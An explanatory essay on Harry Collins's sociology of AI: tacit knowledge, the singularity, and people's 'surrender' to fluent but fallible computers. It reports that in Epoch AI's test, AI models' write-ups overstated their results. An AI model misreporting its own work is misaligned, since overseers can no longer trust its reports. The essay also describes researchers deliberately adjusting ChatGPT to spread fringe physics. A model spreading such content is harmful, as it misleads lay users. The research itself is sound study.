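# Harry Collins on the singularity and the surrender to computers

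## Who is Harry Collins, and what does Collins think human intelligence is?

Harry Collins is a British sociologist of science who studies how people acquire expert knowledge. Since the late 1980s he has used this work to judge what computers can do. In his view, human intelligence belongs to societies, and an individual has it only by taking part in one. He concludes that faster computers will not by themselves lead to a singularity, a predicted point at which machines improve themselves so fast that they far exceed human intelligence. He thinks the more immediate danger is what he calls the surrender, in which people treat computers as authorities even though the machines lack the understanding people assume they have.

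Collins came to the subject more or less by accident. In 1970, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he was looking for a topic for a master's thesis in sociology at the University of Essex and wandered into the university's laboratories, where a group was trying to copy a new kind of laser. In 1972, for his doctorate at the University of Bath, he began studying physicists who were arguing over whether one of them, Joseph Weber, had detected gravitational waves, the minute ripples in space-time that Einstein's theory predicts. He left them for a while to write about AI, returned in the 1990s, and watched from the inside as they confirmed the first accepted detection in 2015. He says the whole study lasted 45 years. He spent much of his career at Cardiff University and is now at University College London. His books on AI include *Artificial Experts* (1990), *The Shape of Actions* (1998),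 written with the philosopher Martin Kusch, and *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018).

### Intelligence as a property of societies

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) argues that the brain produces very little of what a person knows and mostly extracts knowledge from the groups around it. He therefore objects when AI researchers try to reproduce human intelligence by reproducing a brain, as they usually do. He says a person's fluency in a language depends on the surrounding society, just as a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature of the liquid it is dipped into.

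The idea draws on the philosopher Peter Winch's *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), a debt that Fetz and Collins (2018) discuss in *Cracking the Crystal in STS*. Winch builds on Ludwig Wittgenstein's notion of a "form of life", the practices and language that a group shares and through which its members understand the world. Collins uses "socialisation" to mean learning a group's language, skills and judgements by living among its members.

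He pictures the result with a "fractal model" of society. A fractal is a shape whose parts repeat the pattern of the whole, and his example is a cauliflower, with florets inside florets. At the top of the model is what nearly everyone in a society shares, such as the native language, a moral code and a sense of what counts as clean or dirty. Within that group are smaller ones, among them Christians, farmers and scientists. The scientists include physicists, a few of whom study gravitational waves. Groups of every size take in newcomers the same way. A child learns speech and moral concepts in the family, written language at school, and a specialist's language and skills in higher education or an apprenticeship. Since everyone belongs to several groups, Collins describes a person as a molecule whose atoms are groups. People with brown hair do not count as a group, because a newcomer would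 have nothing tacit to learn.

The thermometer comparison leaves out the capacity an individual needs to learn from its surroundings. A cat that grows up in the same household as a child never learns to speak. Collins calls this capacity "socialness", which he defined in 1998 as the capacity to attain social fluency in one or more cultures. He complained that the AI of that period lacked it and substituted mechanical rule-following. His definition does not limit socialness to living things, so his position differs from the claim that machines can never think.

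Collins (2021), in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, supports the collective view by pointing to feral children, who grow up without human company and do not develop normal human capacities. He also points to language, which is a collective accomplishment and keeps changing. These facts show that an individual needs a society to become intelligent. They do not settle whether the society or the individual then holds the knowledge, and Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, doubts that the society does. The argument about AI does not depend on society holding the knowledge. If people become intelligent only through social life, a machine also needs some way to take part in social life to match them, however good its artificial brain.

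### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

Much of what a group teaches its newcomers is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea, and Collins classifies tacit knowledge by why it stays unspoken.

Relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken because of how people happen to deal with one another. Someone keeps a secret, or does not realise that a colleague needs telling. With a bit more effort, they could write the knowledge down. The laser from Collins's master's thesis is the standard example. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Success in building one was easy to judge, because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were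 trying to, and later interviewed scientists at five more in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. Laboratories learned to build the laser through visits, telephone calls and staff exchanges, and often failed even after a visit.

One of the reasons for failure was the length of a wire. The laser needs a very short electrical pulse, which a large capacitor sends through a lead to the top electrode. A long lead has a high inductance, meaning that it resists sudden changes in current, and the laser then does not fire. As Collins told Physics Today, someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. People who had seen a working laser built a complicated metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. In the early days they copied this arrangement,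 and with it the short lead, without knowing why it mattered. (This detail comes from Collins's later accounts. The 1974 paper mentions the inductance of a transformer, which builders had thought insignificant.)

The essay *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether this was knowledge at all, since nobody seems to have known anything about the lead, which was short only as a by-product of copying. That is a fair objection to the word "knowledge", but something the laser needed still passed between laboratories through personal contact and not on paper. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, calls such cases "unrecognized knowledge" and observes that scientists come to recognise and explain much of it as a field matures. Once they understood the lead, one more sentence in the instructions would have been enough. The laser is therefore good evidence that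 experts learn by contact, but it isn't evidence that some knowledge can never be written down.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle is to steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance (r ∼ v²/α). No human can ride by calculating this, but Collins thinks a robot with faster reactions might, so he doesn't see somatic tacit knowledge as a special barrier to machines.

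He does see one in collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a social group and which people acquire only by taking part in its life. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) contrast a salute, which is the same movement every time, with a greeting, which has to change with the occasion. The same greeting gesture in the wrong company can come across as joking, hostile or mad.

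Taber thinks Collins claims too much when he says that nobody could ever spell this knowledge out. If people can detect the cues that make one greeting right and another wrong, somebody could in principle list the cues and program them into a machine. In 1974, Collins had given a reason to doubt this, using the example of the letter x in algebra. A pupil who can solve equations also knows that x means the same in chalk, in print and in speech, that it may stand for another number in the next problem, and that a capital X is sometimes a different symbol. Anyone who tries to complete the list ends up recording every past use of x, and that record does not show how to use x next time. This is a strong argument against programs that run on hand-written rules. It is weaker against a system that learns from examples, and Collins and Thorne accept that neural networks, which learn that way, come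 much closer than earlier AI to being embedded in human societies.

### Interactional expertise and the Imitation Game

Joining a group normally means doing what its members do, but in the late 1990s Collins found that he could hold technical conversations with gravitational-wave physicists even though he could not do their calculations or help build their apparatus. He called this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a specialist group's language without the ability to do its practical work.

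In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) trace the underlying idea to an earlier quarrel about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that computers could not be intelligent because they had no bodies. Douglas Lenat, an AI pioneer, replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman almost totally disabled from birth who, according to the neurologist Oliver Sacks, spoke fluently. Collins distinguished between a society and an individual. A society whose members could not play tennis would never develop a language of tennis, but one individual can learn what it is to play by talking to players. So the lack of a body need not keep a single machine out of human society. Collins still held that computers could not be intelligent, because nobody could socialise them. Collins and Evans concede that Sacks is not a reliable source on Madeleine's case, since he was writing for a different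 purpose.

Collins tests for interactional expertise with the Imitation Game, the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. A judge sends written questions to hidden players, one of whom is pretending to belong to a group. Blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. The theory predicts this result because blind people spend their lives surrounded by the talk of sighted people.

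Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes playing an imitation game himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist from the field both answered. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists read the two sets of answers, knowing that one was his. Seven said they could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. The rules helped him, as Collins and Evans report that the game excluded mathematical and personal questions and that editing removed obvious signs of style. The result shows that a sociologist could discuss the substance of the field like an insider, which is all that interactional expertise requires.

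In 2015, after several years of attending about one meeting a year, he tried again with eight new questions and a wider range of people answering and marking them. The maximum score was 32.

| Who answered | Average score from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average score from two social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
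| Three physicists from other specialties | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

Very few people took part, and Collins organised the experiment, played in it and reported it himself. Even so, the specialists placed him near their own colleagues and well above physicists from the same department. The social scientists in the right-hand column could hardly tell anyone apart, and Collins infers from this that the public is easy to fool. He also found that his knowledge had gone out of date. When asked why a detector might be put underground, he gave a reason that had been right ten years earlier but that the field had since dropped. This fits the thermometer comparison rather well, because a thermometer's reading drifts once it is taken out of the liquid.

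### Repair and the six levels of AI

Fluent speakers constantly fix one another's speech. When someone mutters, the listener usually works out the words from context without noticing. Collins calls this repair, and argues that people do the same for machines. For example, he uses a calculator to convert his height to centimetres, multiplying 69 inches by 2.54, and gets 175.26. He reads this as 175, because a person's height changes slightly even with breathing and so can't be given that exactly. Knowing how far to round a height is part of arithmetic, and he does that part himself, yet he comes away thinking that the calculator is better at arithmetic than he is.

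Repair is the basis of a scale on which Collins sorts the ambitions of AI:

- Level I, engineered intelligence, covers the devices that already run washing machines, power stations and missile launchers.
- Level II, asymmetrical prostheses, covers machines such as calculators and Siri that take over a human job while people repair what the machines put out.
- Level III, symmetrical culture-consumers, would repair human speech as well as humans repair theirs, and would absorb a culture as people do.
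- Level IV, humanity-challenging culture-consumers, would do the same by broadly the same internal process as a human being.
- Level V, an autonomous human-like society, would consist of machines with human-like bodies that develop cultures of their own.
- Level VI, an autonomous alien society, would have an intelligence so foreign that people would not know what to ask it in a Turing test.

Collins thinks that those who fear a singularity have something like level V in mind. In 2021 he placed existing AI at the top of level II and called the next step huge. The boundary between levels I and II hardly matters to him, because at both levels people do the repairing. A level III machine must also do repairs, and for that it must understand the social setting of whatever comes up. He illustrates the gap with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go better than any human. Those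 games have fixed rules and a fixed end, but a human opponent in April 2020 would first have made small talk about the pandemic and would have known what was appropriate to say.

Programmers could make a calculator round off heights, and Collins grants that they can fix any particular failure once somebody has pointed it out. But he expects new failures without end, because language and society keep changing. He also rejects a proposal by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of deep learning, to give machines a large built-in stock of common sense. That common sense would be Western, whereas a child can grow up into any culture, and a level III machine would have to be able to do the same. Collins would test such a machine with a demanding Turing test of its grasp of social context and its ability to repair broken speech. The machine would not have to be conscious, and he writes that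 he would be "delighted" to see one pass.

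## Why does Collins reject the singularity, and has AI progress refuted the argument?

The best-known case for a singularity comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who works on AI at Google, but the core idea dates back to 1965. That year, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities would design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Kurzweil (2005) turned this argument into a forecast with dates in *The Singularity Is Near*.

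Kurzweil's dates depend on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technology gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. In 2005 he thought the computing power a dollar buys was doubling about every year. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, the 2024 sequel, he gives a doubling time of about sixteen months and calculates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the first book came out.

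His argument runs roughly as follows:

- Human intelligence comes from the brain, and engineers can work out how the brain produces it and copy the method. In 2005 Kurzweil expected a detailed understanding of every brain region within two decades.
- More computing power lets machines match the brain and then pass it. Kurzweil does not think that computing power alone makes a machine intelligent, but he calls it an enabling factor. By his figures, electronic signals travel at least three million times faster than signals in the brain.
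- Machines that can do engineering as well as people will be able to read and rewrite their own programs. Each generation will build a smarter one, in a cycle that keeps speeding up.

Kurzweil expects a machine to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029 and the singularity to come around 2045. He describes the singularity as a merger, in which people connect their brains to computers and expand their intelligence millions of times over. Collins considers a grimmer version, in which clever computers build cleverer ones until "we will be lucky if they keep us as pets". His objection applies to both versions because both require machines to match human intelligence first.

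### The premise that Collins denies

Collins objects to the assumption that intelligence sits in the individual brain, though he does not dispute that computers are getting faster. In the 2024 paper, he traces the fear of a singularity to this assumption and to an old-fashioned view of science in which brains produce knowledge and more brain means more knowledge. In his view, even a perfect copy of a brain would need a society to learn from.

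Collins and Kurzweil disagree most sharply over the internet. Kurzweil expects machines to find all of civilisation's knowledge there and master it. Collins thinks this confuses what is on the internet with the sum of human knowledge. Groups leave much of what they know unwritten, and much of what people do write is wrong, confused or meant to mislead. People learn what to trust from the groups that bring them up, starting with the family. Collins speculates that a small child gets its first notion of truth from parents who call a rattle a rattle every time. He then imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and who learns only from the internet. Though conscious, it would meet every possible opinion and form no stable picture of the world. He thinks an LLM starts out in much the same position, and that this explains why ChatGPT made up facts as fluently as it reported them.

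That explanation now needs some qualification. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne asked a panel of LLMs whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them answered that they do not. They attributed this to agreement in the written record and to developers' manual corrections. Evidently, text and correction can give a model that has had no childhood a fairly stable picture of settled matters.

Collins's objection is about upbringing, so it applies only while machines cannot be socialised as people are. He suggests that developers who want a machine with human moral judgement would have to bring it up in a family, as researchers once tried to do with the apes Washoe and Nim Chimpsky. He thinks computers are more promising candidates than apes. The machine would have to understand speech and recognise objects, abilities that he writes "no longer seem beyond the reach of future technology". Collins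 and Thorne also imagine placing an LLM among gravitational-wave physicists, to learn from their talk as Collins did. Like Collins, it would still lack a general training in physics, so they think a machine would have to pass through human groups in roughly the order that people do. The argument implies that more computing power will not bring about a singularity unless somebody also finds a way to socialise machines, but it does not show that a singularity is impossible.

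The philosopher Céline Budding (2025), in *What do large language models know?*, argues that LLMs can already acquire tacit knowledge. Budding uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, which is roughly that a system tacitly knows a rule if a single structure inside it causes all the behaviour the rule describes. Collins could accept this without conceding much, because he wants to know whether a machine can pass for a member of a group as the group changes, and he says he is not concerned with what goes on inside it. A model might tacitly know English grammar in Davies's sense and still not know how a particular group of physicists regards a particular journal.

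Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, cites a survey of experts to support the view that AI may need little embodiment. Collins largely agrees, though this would be a serious objection to Hubert Dreyfus. Collins wrote in 2024 that the power of language removes much of the need for robots, as he had earlier concluded from the case of Madeleine.

AI's development since 2005 partly supports Collins. Kurzweil expected engineers to reach human-level intelligence by decoding the brain, but the detailed understanding he predicted has not arrived. The breakthrough came from training neural networks on what human societies had written, which Collins and Thorne call a triumph for the sociology of knowledge. Kurzweil's timetable has held up better than his predicted method. He has kept to 2029, the date he first gave in 1999, despite Collins and Thorne's joke that the great breakthrough in AI is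 always the same number of years away.

### Closed domains and frontier science

Collins accepts that machines can surpass people in what he calls closed spaces, where the rules are fixed or somebody has already cleaned up the data. His September 2026 essay, *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, lists chess, Go, medical X-rays, mathematical problems and protein folding as examples. He adds that computers can make discoveries in such spaces that humans cannot, because humans lack the speed or endurance.

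He includes whole sciences in this concession. In hypernormal science, researchers agree so completely on methods and assumptions that progress means solving set puzzles, and only time and money limit how many they solve. His example is molecular biology. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), Anthropic announced on 23 September that a system of 950 agents running on its model Claude had made its first discovery in that field. Collins's account allows for this sort of result, and he and his colleagues had already called molecular biology hypernormal in 2023.

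Other science is open, because scientists have to decide what to look for and what counts as a result. Collins illustrates the difference with BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to work out which observations to trust. According to the essay's introduction, doing science means belonging to a community that can invent new language for unforeseen problems, and AI that stays outside such a community can never make a genuine discovery.

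Collins and Thorne add that when an idea is new, almost nobody has written about it. Small groups of experts who trust one another talk over new ideas and reject most of them, usually rightly. An LLM learns from the statistics of written text, so at this stage it has hardly anything to learn from.

Their main evidence is a 2014 study in which Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor. The paper argued that the field's standard detectors, which send light through tubes with the air pumped out, could not detect the waves. One physicist called it "professionally done", with clear figures and mostly explained equations, but they all chose to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little, and the journal's contributors mostly cited one another. The paper also reminded them of other cranky attacks on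 relativity, and something about its style was wrong. They knew they were taking a risk, and one mentioned the danger of missing "an unknown Einstein".

Several of these reasons can be partly traced in written records. A program could count citations or look up an author's record, and Collins and Thorne concede that an LLM might "stumble on" similar criteria. But they argue that purely statistical criteria would exclude every radical idea along with the crank ones. Physicists considered Joseph Weber's wilder claims because he had earned their respect. Collins and Thorne do not report showing the fringe paper to an LLM, so although their study shows a good deal about how physicists judge a paper, it does not establish whether a model would judge it differently.

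In a much larger survey, reported in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that LLMs had derived from the scientists' own papers. The models did worst in fields where several schools of thought compete and researchers have to interpret findings in context. None of them proposed, unprompted, that an effect might not exist, which human scientists do more freely. Collins would expect both results. He would be less comfortable with the finding that a fairly small model, which Evans trained on the scientists' ratings, picked up nuances of their taste and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. Such taste is a good example of tacit knowledge, and the model acquired at least some of it from ratings, without taking part in laboratory work.

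LLMs might also struggle at the frontier of science for other reasons. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* describes the view of Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that LLMs lack a physically consistent model of the world in which to experiment. In such a simulation, an AI could cut an elevator cable and watch what happens, and so test ideas that no text describes. If Zahavy is right, a machine needs a way to run experiments more than it needs contact with other scientists.

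A bigger problem for Collins is how to tell an open field from a closed one. Collins and Thorne write that if computers contribute new knowledge to a domain, the domain "must be close to being hypernormal". Read that way, the theory cannot fail, because any field in which AI succeeds is counted as closed. It can be used to make predictions only if someone classifies the field beforehand, as Collins and his colleagues did with molecular biology.

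### The goat puzzle

Collins and Thorne ran a small experiment of their own, based on the Monty Hall problem. A game-show host hides a car in one of three boxes and a goat in each of the other two. The contestant chooses box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to show a goat, and offers the contestant the chance to switch. The car is equally likely to be in any of the boxes, which gives three cases:

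| Car is in | Host opens | Staying with A wins | Switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B or C | car | goat |
| B | C | goat | car |
| C | B | goat | car |

Switching gives a 2/3 chance of winning the car, so a contestant who wants the car should switch. For the same reason, staying gives a 2/3 chance of getting a goat.

In late April 2025 Collins and Thorne told 20 LLMs that a few survivors of an apocalypse were playing this game, and asked whether the contestant should switch. All 20 advised switching, to win the car. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but only as background. Claude, for instance, remarked on the "limited resources" of such a world but said the mathematics stayed the same. Collins and Thorne put the same question to people and kept ten answers. All ten thought that a goat, which gives milk and meat, might now be worth more than a car. Some had a weaker grasp of the odds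 than the LLMs, and two of them thought the chances were 50:50. One wanted to switch to the open box to be certain of getting the goat.

The contrast is striking, but the experiment was limited. Collins and Thorne discarded four of the fourteen people's replies, two because they gave no reason and two because they got stuck disputing the original puzzle. The people also had help, because Collins and Thorne first explained the standard puzzle and its solution to them. Anyone who has just heard the solution may well suspect that the apocalypse is there for a reason. The 20 models came from only ten companies, with six models from OpenAI and four from Google, and all are now more than a year and a half old.

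It is also unclear whether the models failed because they lacked social understanding. Collins and Thorne describe a fault called overshadowing, in which a familiar problem appears so often in a model's training text that the model overlooks a change in the wording. When the writer Nikhil Anand told GPT-4o that somebody had put a dead cat in a box with a radioactive isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later, the model answered 50%, as if this were Schrödinger's thought experiment. Knowing that a dead cat stays dead doesn't require belonging to a society. Collins and Thorne note that the goat answers may have the same cause.

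They expect LLMs to pass the goat test within a year or two, because people will write about it or developers will insert the answer. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors in the puzzle were made of glass, and it still advised switching, though the contestant could see the car. A year or so later it got this right, which they explain in the same way. But if a wrong answer shows that a model lacks understanding and a right one shows that it has read the answer, no result on this puzzle can count against the theory. The paper also reports a result that is awkward for the theory. Collins made up a version in which the doors are opaque but the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and the authors admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

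A fairer test would use many new puzzles, each with a different twist from everyday life, written after the models' training had ended and kept offline. People would get the same instructions as the models. If the models did as well as people on the first attempt, text absorbed in training could not explain the result. Nobody seems to have published such a test, or a retest of the goat puzzle on newer models. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) comes closest, with a variant in which the contestant wants one particular sheep that a billionaire has lost. Staying is again the right choice, with a 2/3 chance of success. But this puzzle states what the contestant wants, which Collins and Thorne left the reader to work out.

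### The results of 2026

AI's most dramatic results have been in mathematics. Andreas Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes an AI-generated proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n grids of numbers grows as n^2.25 and no more slowly. Decades of human work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true answer to be 2.

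The proof does not refute Collins's main argument, because he had already conceded that computers could solve mathematical problems. It does refute Collins and Thorne's stronger claim that LLMs seem to get cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer" and putting more in writing. No human had written down this result, and the experts were leaning towards a different one. Mathematics is also not entirely closed, because although the rules for checking a proof are fixed, mathematicians invent concepts and decide which ones are worth having. If they began to adopt concepts that an AI had introduced, Collins's claim about new language would be hard to defend.

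Collins and Thorne also write that LLMs fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions that the written record does not discuss. The ARC-AGI-3 test comes close to checking this by putting systems into small, unfamiliar games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Novelty alone is clearly no longer a barrier. But the games have fixed rules and require no knowledge of how people live, so the scores provide little evidence about socialisation.

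### Does self-improvement need a society?

Kurzweil's cycle requires a machine that can improve AI, but not obviously one that can greet people properly or guess that survivors want goats. Much of the work of improving AI is easy to check, since a program either runs or crashes, and a new training method either raises a model's score or doesn't. Collins himself says that machines can far outdo people where the rules are fixed and the machines can practise without limit. If AI research is mostly like that, machines could speed up their own development without joining a human group. This is the most serious gap in his case against the singularity, because his argument concerns what it takes to match human intelligence, and self-improvement may need much less.

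Collins could answer that somebody still has to decide what counts as an improvement. Machines that train against checkable scores will get better at whatever the scores measure, but not necessarily at judging a fringe paper. They might far surpass people in mathematics and programming and still fall below the third of his six levels, where a machine understands social context as people do. Whether that would be a singularity depends partly on the definition, but it would change the world a great deal.

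So far, machines have had trouble with the inventive part of the work, even when the goal is easy to measure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

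Collins might take this as a sign that new ideas come from communities of researchers. An equally natural explanation is that these models were not yet good enough, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. A better test would give one set of models access to researchers' conversations, deny it to another set, and compare the methods they invented. If the models without access invented methods as good as the human one, Kurzweil's cycle could run without socialisation.

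## What is the surrender, and is it happening?

Collins's "Surrender" is the danger that people will forget what computers cannot do and enslave themselves to "stupid computers". He thought this danger was already present in 2018. In 2021 he described the victims as people so taken in by hype that they treat such machines as unquestionable authorities. He calls this the "computer says no" syndrome, a phrase familiar from the British television comedy *Little Britain*, in which a clerk types in each request and says the computer has refused it.

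Collins does not set out the process step by step, but his examples suggest how it works. A machine produces something that looks official or reads fluently, and people infer that whatever produced it understands the matter, as they would with a person. They then defer to it, sometimes against their own judgement, and stop making the repairs that normally keep a machine's mistakes from doing harm. Rounding off a calculator's answer is one such repair, and the surrender begins when people no longer feel entitled to make them.

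### The airline ticket and the Post Office

Timms (2018), in *Computer says*, a review of the book, describes one of Collins's own cases, in which he had to buy a new airline ticket because the airline's computer did not recognise Harry Collins and Harold Collins as the same person. Most people in Britain know that Harry can be short for Harold, and a clerk could have corrected the mistake in seconds. Baum (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a similar complaint in the book, about customer-service workers who are less helpful than they could be because they mindlessly follow their computers.

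Timms objects that a computer is neither stupid nor intelligent, and that Collins falls into the anthropomorphism he warns against by calling it stupid. In Timms's view, the computer merely presents rules that people devised. Timms thinks the real danger is the power that computers give to people in large organisations. This is a good objection to the airline case. The clerk may have known that Harry was Harold but had no authority to act on it. If so, nobody credited the machine with understanding. The airline had taken away its staff's power to make repairs, and could solve the problem by giving it back.

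The Post Office scandal did far more harm. Faults in Horizon, the accounting system in Britain's post office branches, made money appear to be missing. Courts convicted hundreds of subpostmasters, who ran the branches, of fraud and related offences. The evidence against them came almost entirely from digital technology, according to McGuire and Renaud's *Harm injustice and technology* (2023). Horizon was conventional software, not AI, but Collins still cites the scandal as a warning and notes that the technology was old.

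Many subpostmasters tried to correct the machine by protesting that its figures were wrong, but the institutions around them believed the machine. The law encouraged this, because courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless somebody produced evidence otherwise. The Daily Telegraph (2024) reports that Stephen Mason, a retired barrister, had spent a decade calling for a change to this rule. He and other barristers said that Horizon's bugs would never have come to light without a group legal action by subpostmasters. The newspaper adds that the truth would have emerged much sooner under American rules on disclosing evidence. The scandal therefore supports both Timms and Collins, since the subpostmasters were up against an organisation as well as a computer.

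Dan McQuillan, a lecturer in computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, expects AI to cause similar injustices on a much larger scale. He points out in Goldsmiths' *AI will create many more Post Office scandals, says academic* that Horizon and AI are both fallible.

### Why fluency makes errors harder to resist

Horizon produced accounts, but an LLM produces prose, which people have long had good reason to treat as a sign of competence. Anyone who can talk fluently about gravitational waves has normally spent years among physicists. An LLM can produce the same kind of talk without those years, so listeners can no longer judge expertise by fluency.

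Collins came across the problem when he asked ChatGPT who he was and it listed six books he had supposedly written. One had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, one did not seem to exist, and two were other people's books with altered titles. The format and style gave an innocent reader no reason to doubt the list. An anonymous referee of his 2024 paper objected that a later version of ChatGPT no longer made such mistakes about him. Collins replied that a machine with unpredictable errors is worse than one with predictable errors. He argues that as long as a machine can still make an occasional devastating mistake, its convincing performance is "a danger not a success", because people find it harder and harder to resist.

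Sensible people can surrender to computers. Suppose a system is right 99 times in 100, its user alone would be right 90 times, and the user cannot tell which of the system's answers are wrong. The user will do best by accepting every answer, including the wrong ones. As machines improve, this policy becomes more sensible for the individual, and fewer people stay in the habit of checking.

Collins fears that the habit could disappear. He thinks machines that talk like members of a social group may come to shape what the group believes and whom it trusts. The machines would then be socialising people, whereas the original problem was how to socialise machines. He finds this "far more terrifying than the singularity", because slaves at least know they are enslaved and can revolt.

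### The fringe-physics chatbots

In November 2025 Collins and four colleagues, two of them physicists, tried to show how easily a fluent machine could mislead people. They made two customised versions of ChatGPT 5.1 and gave each ten papers from viXra, an online archive that hosts much fringe science. One set dealt with gravitational waves and the other with the fine-structure constant, a number of about 1/137 that measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. The team instructed the chatbots to keep to the uploaded papers and turned off internet access, but did not retrain the model.

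Experts in each field then gave marks out of ten to the customised chatbots and to standard ChatGPT. On gravitational waves, the two sets of marks were as follows:

| Question | Standard ChatGPT | Fringe version |
|---|---|---|
| Do gravitational waves exist? | 7 and 9 | 1 and 0 |
| What are they? | 7 and 9 | 0.5 and 2 |
| Is it possible to detect them? | 8 and 9 | 1 and 2 |
| Has anyone detected them? | 7 and 6 | 2 and 1 |
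| Has LIGO detected them? | 8 and 7 | 2 and 2 |
| Are there other ways to detect them? | 8 and 10 | 2 and 1 |

The averages are 7.9 for the standard model and 1.4 for the fringe version. On the fine-structure constant, standard ChatGPT's marks ranged from 6 to 10, while the fringe version got two zeros on three of the five questions. The fringe version's answers could sound quite orthodox. When asked about LIGO, the American observatory that made the first accepted detection, the gravitational-wave chatbot agreed that LIGO had picked up real signals, but it described them as waves in a field or in the vacuum and denied that they were ripples in space-time.

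Collins and his colleagues conclude that anyone could "malign" an LLM in this way on any subject. By "malign" they mean adjusting an AI system so that it spreads harmful or misleading content.

The team did not test any lay readers, although their warning depends on how such readers would react. Their evidence is that the non-physicists on the team could not have spotted the errors without help. This is plausible and fits Collins's 2015 imitation game, where outsiders were also poor judges. But people who fail to spot an error may still not believe it or act on it. The team also admits that nobody is likely to come across these particular chatbots, which were in any case only following instructions. The study shows that malignment is easy, but not how often people defer to a machine that is wrong.

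### Experiments with wrong advice

Baum complains that Collins does not discuss the surrender in any depth and should have kept it out of the book's title. Psychologists already called much of it automation bias and had learned a good deal about what reduces it, but Baum found none of this research in the book. Several experiments published in 2026 test the idea with chatbots. They avoid the ambiguity of the airline case because participants were free to reject the chatbot's output.

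*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses a similar term, "cognitive surrender", for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the intuitive wrong answer to others.

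In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles and adopted 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them. The 79.8% probably overstates the surrender, because many people would have given the intuitive wrong answer anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, since the researchers randomly assigned who had a chatbot and when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

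Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to test whether people would still admit ignorance when they could consult AI. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*, and chose an AI model that almost always answered wrongly. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it only 6%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, access to AI cut correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so it must have led some people away from answers they would have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised it from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

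Participants had little reason to suspect that a chatbot would be very bad at film trivia, and little depended on the answers. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether people stop admitting ignorance to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

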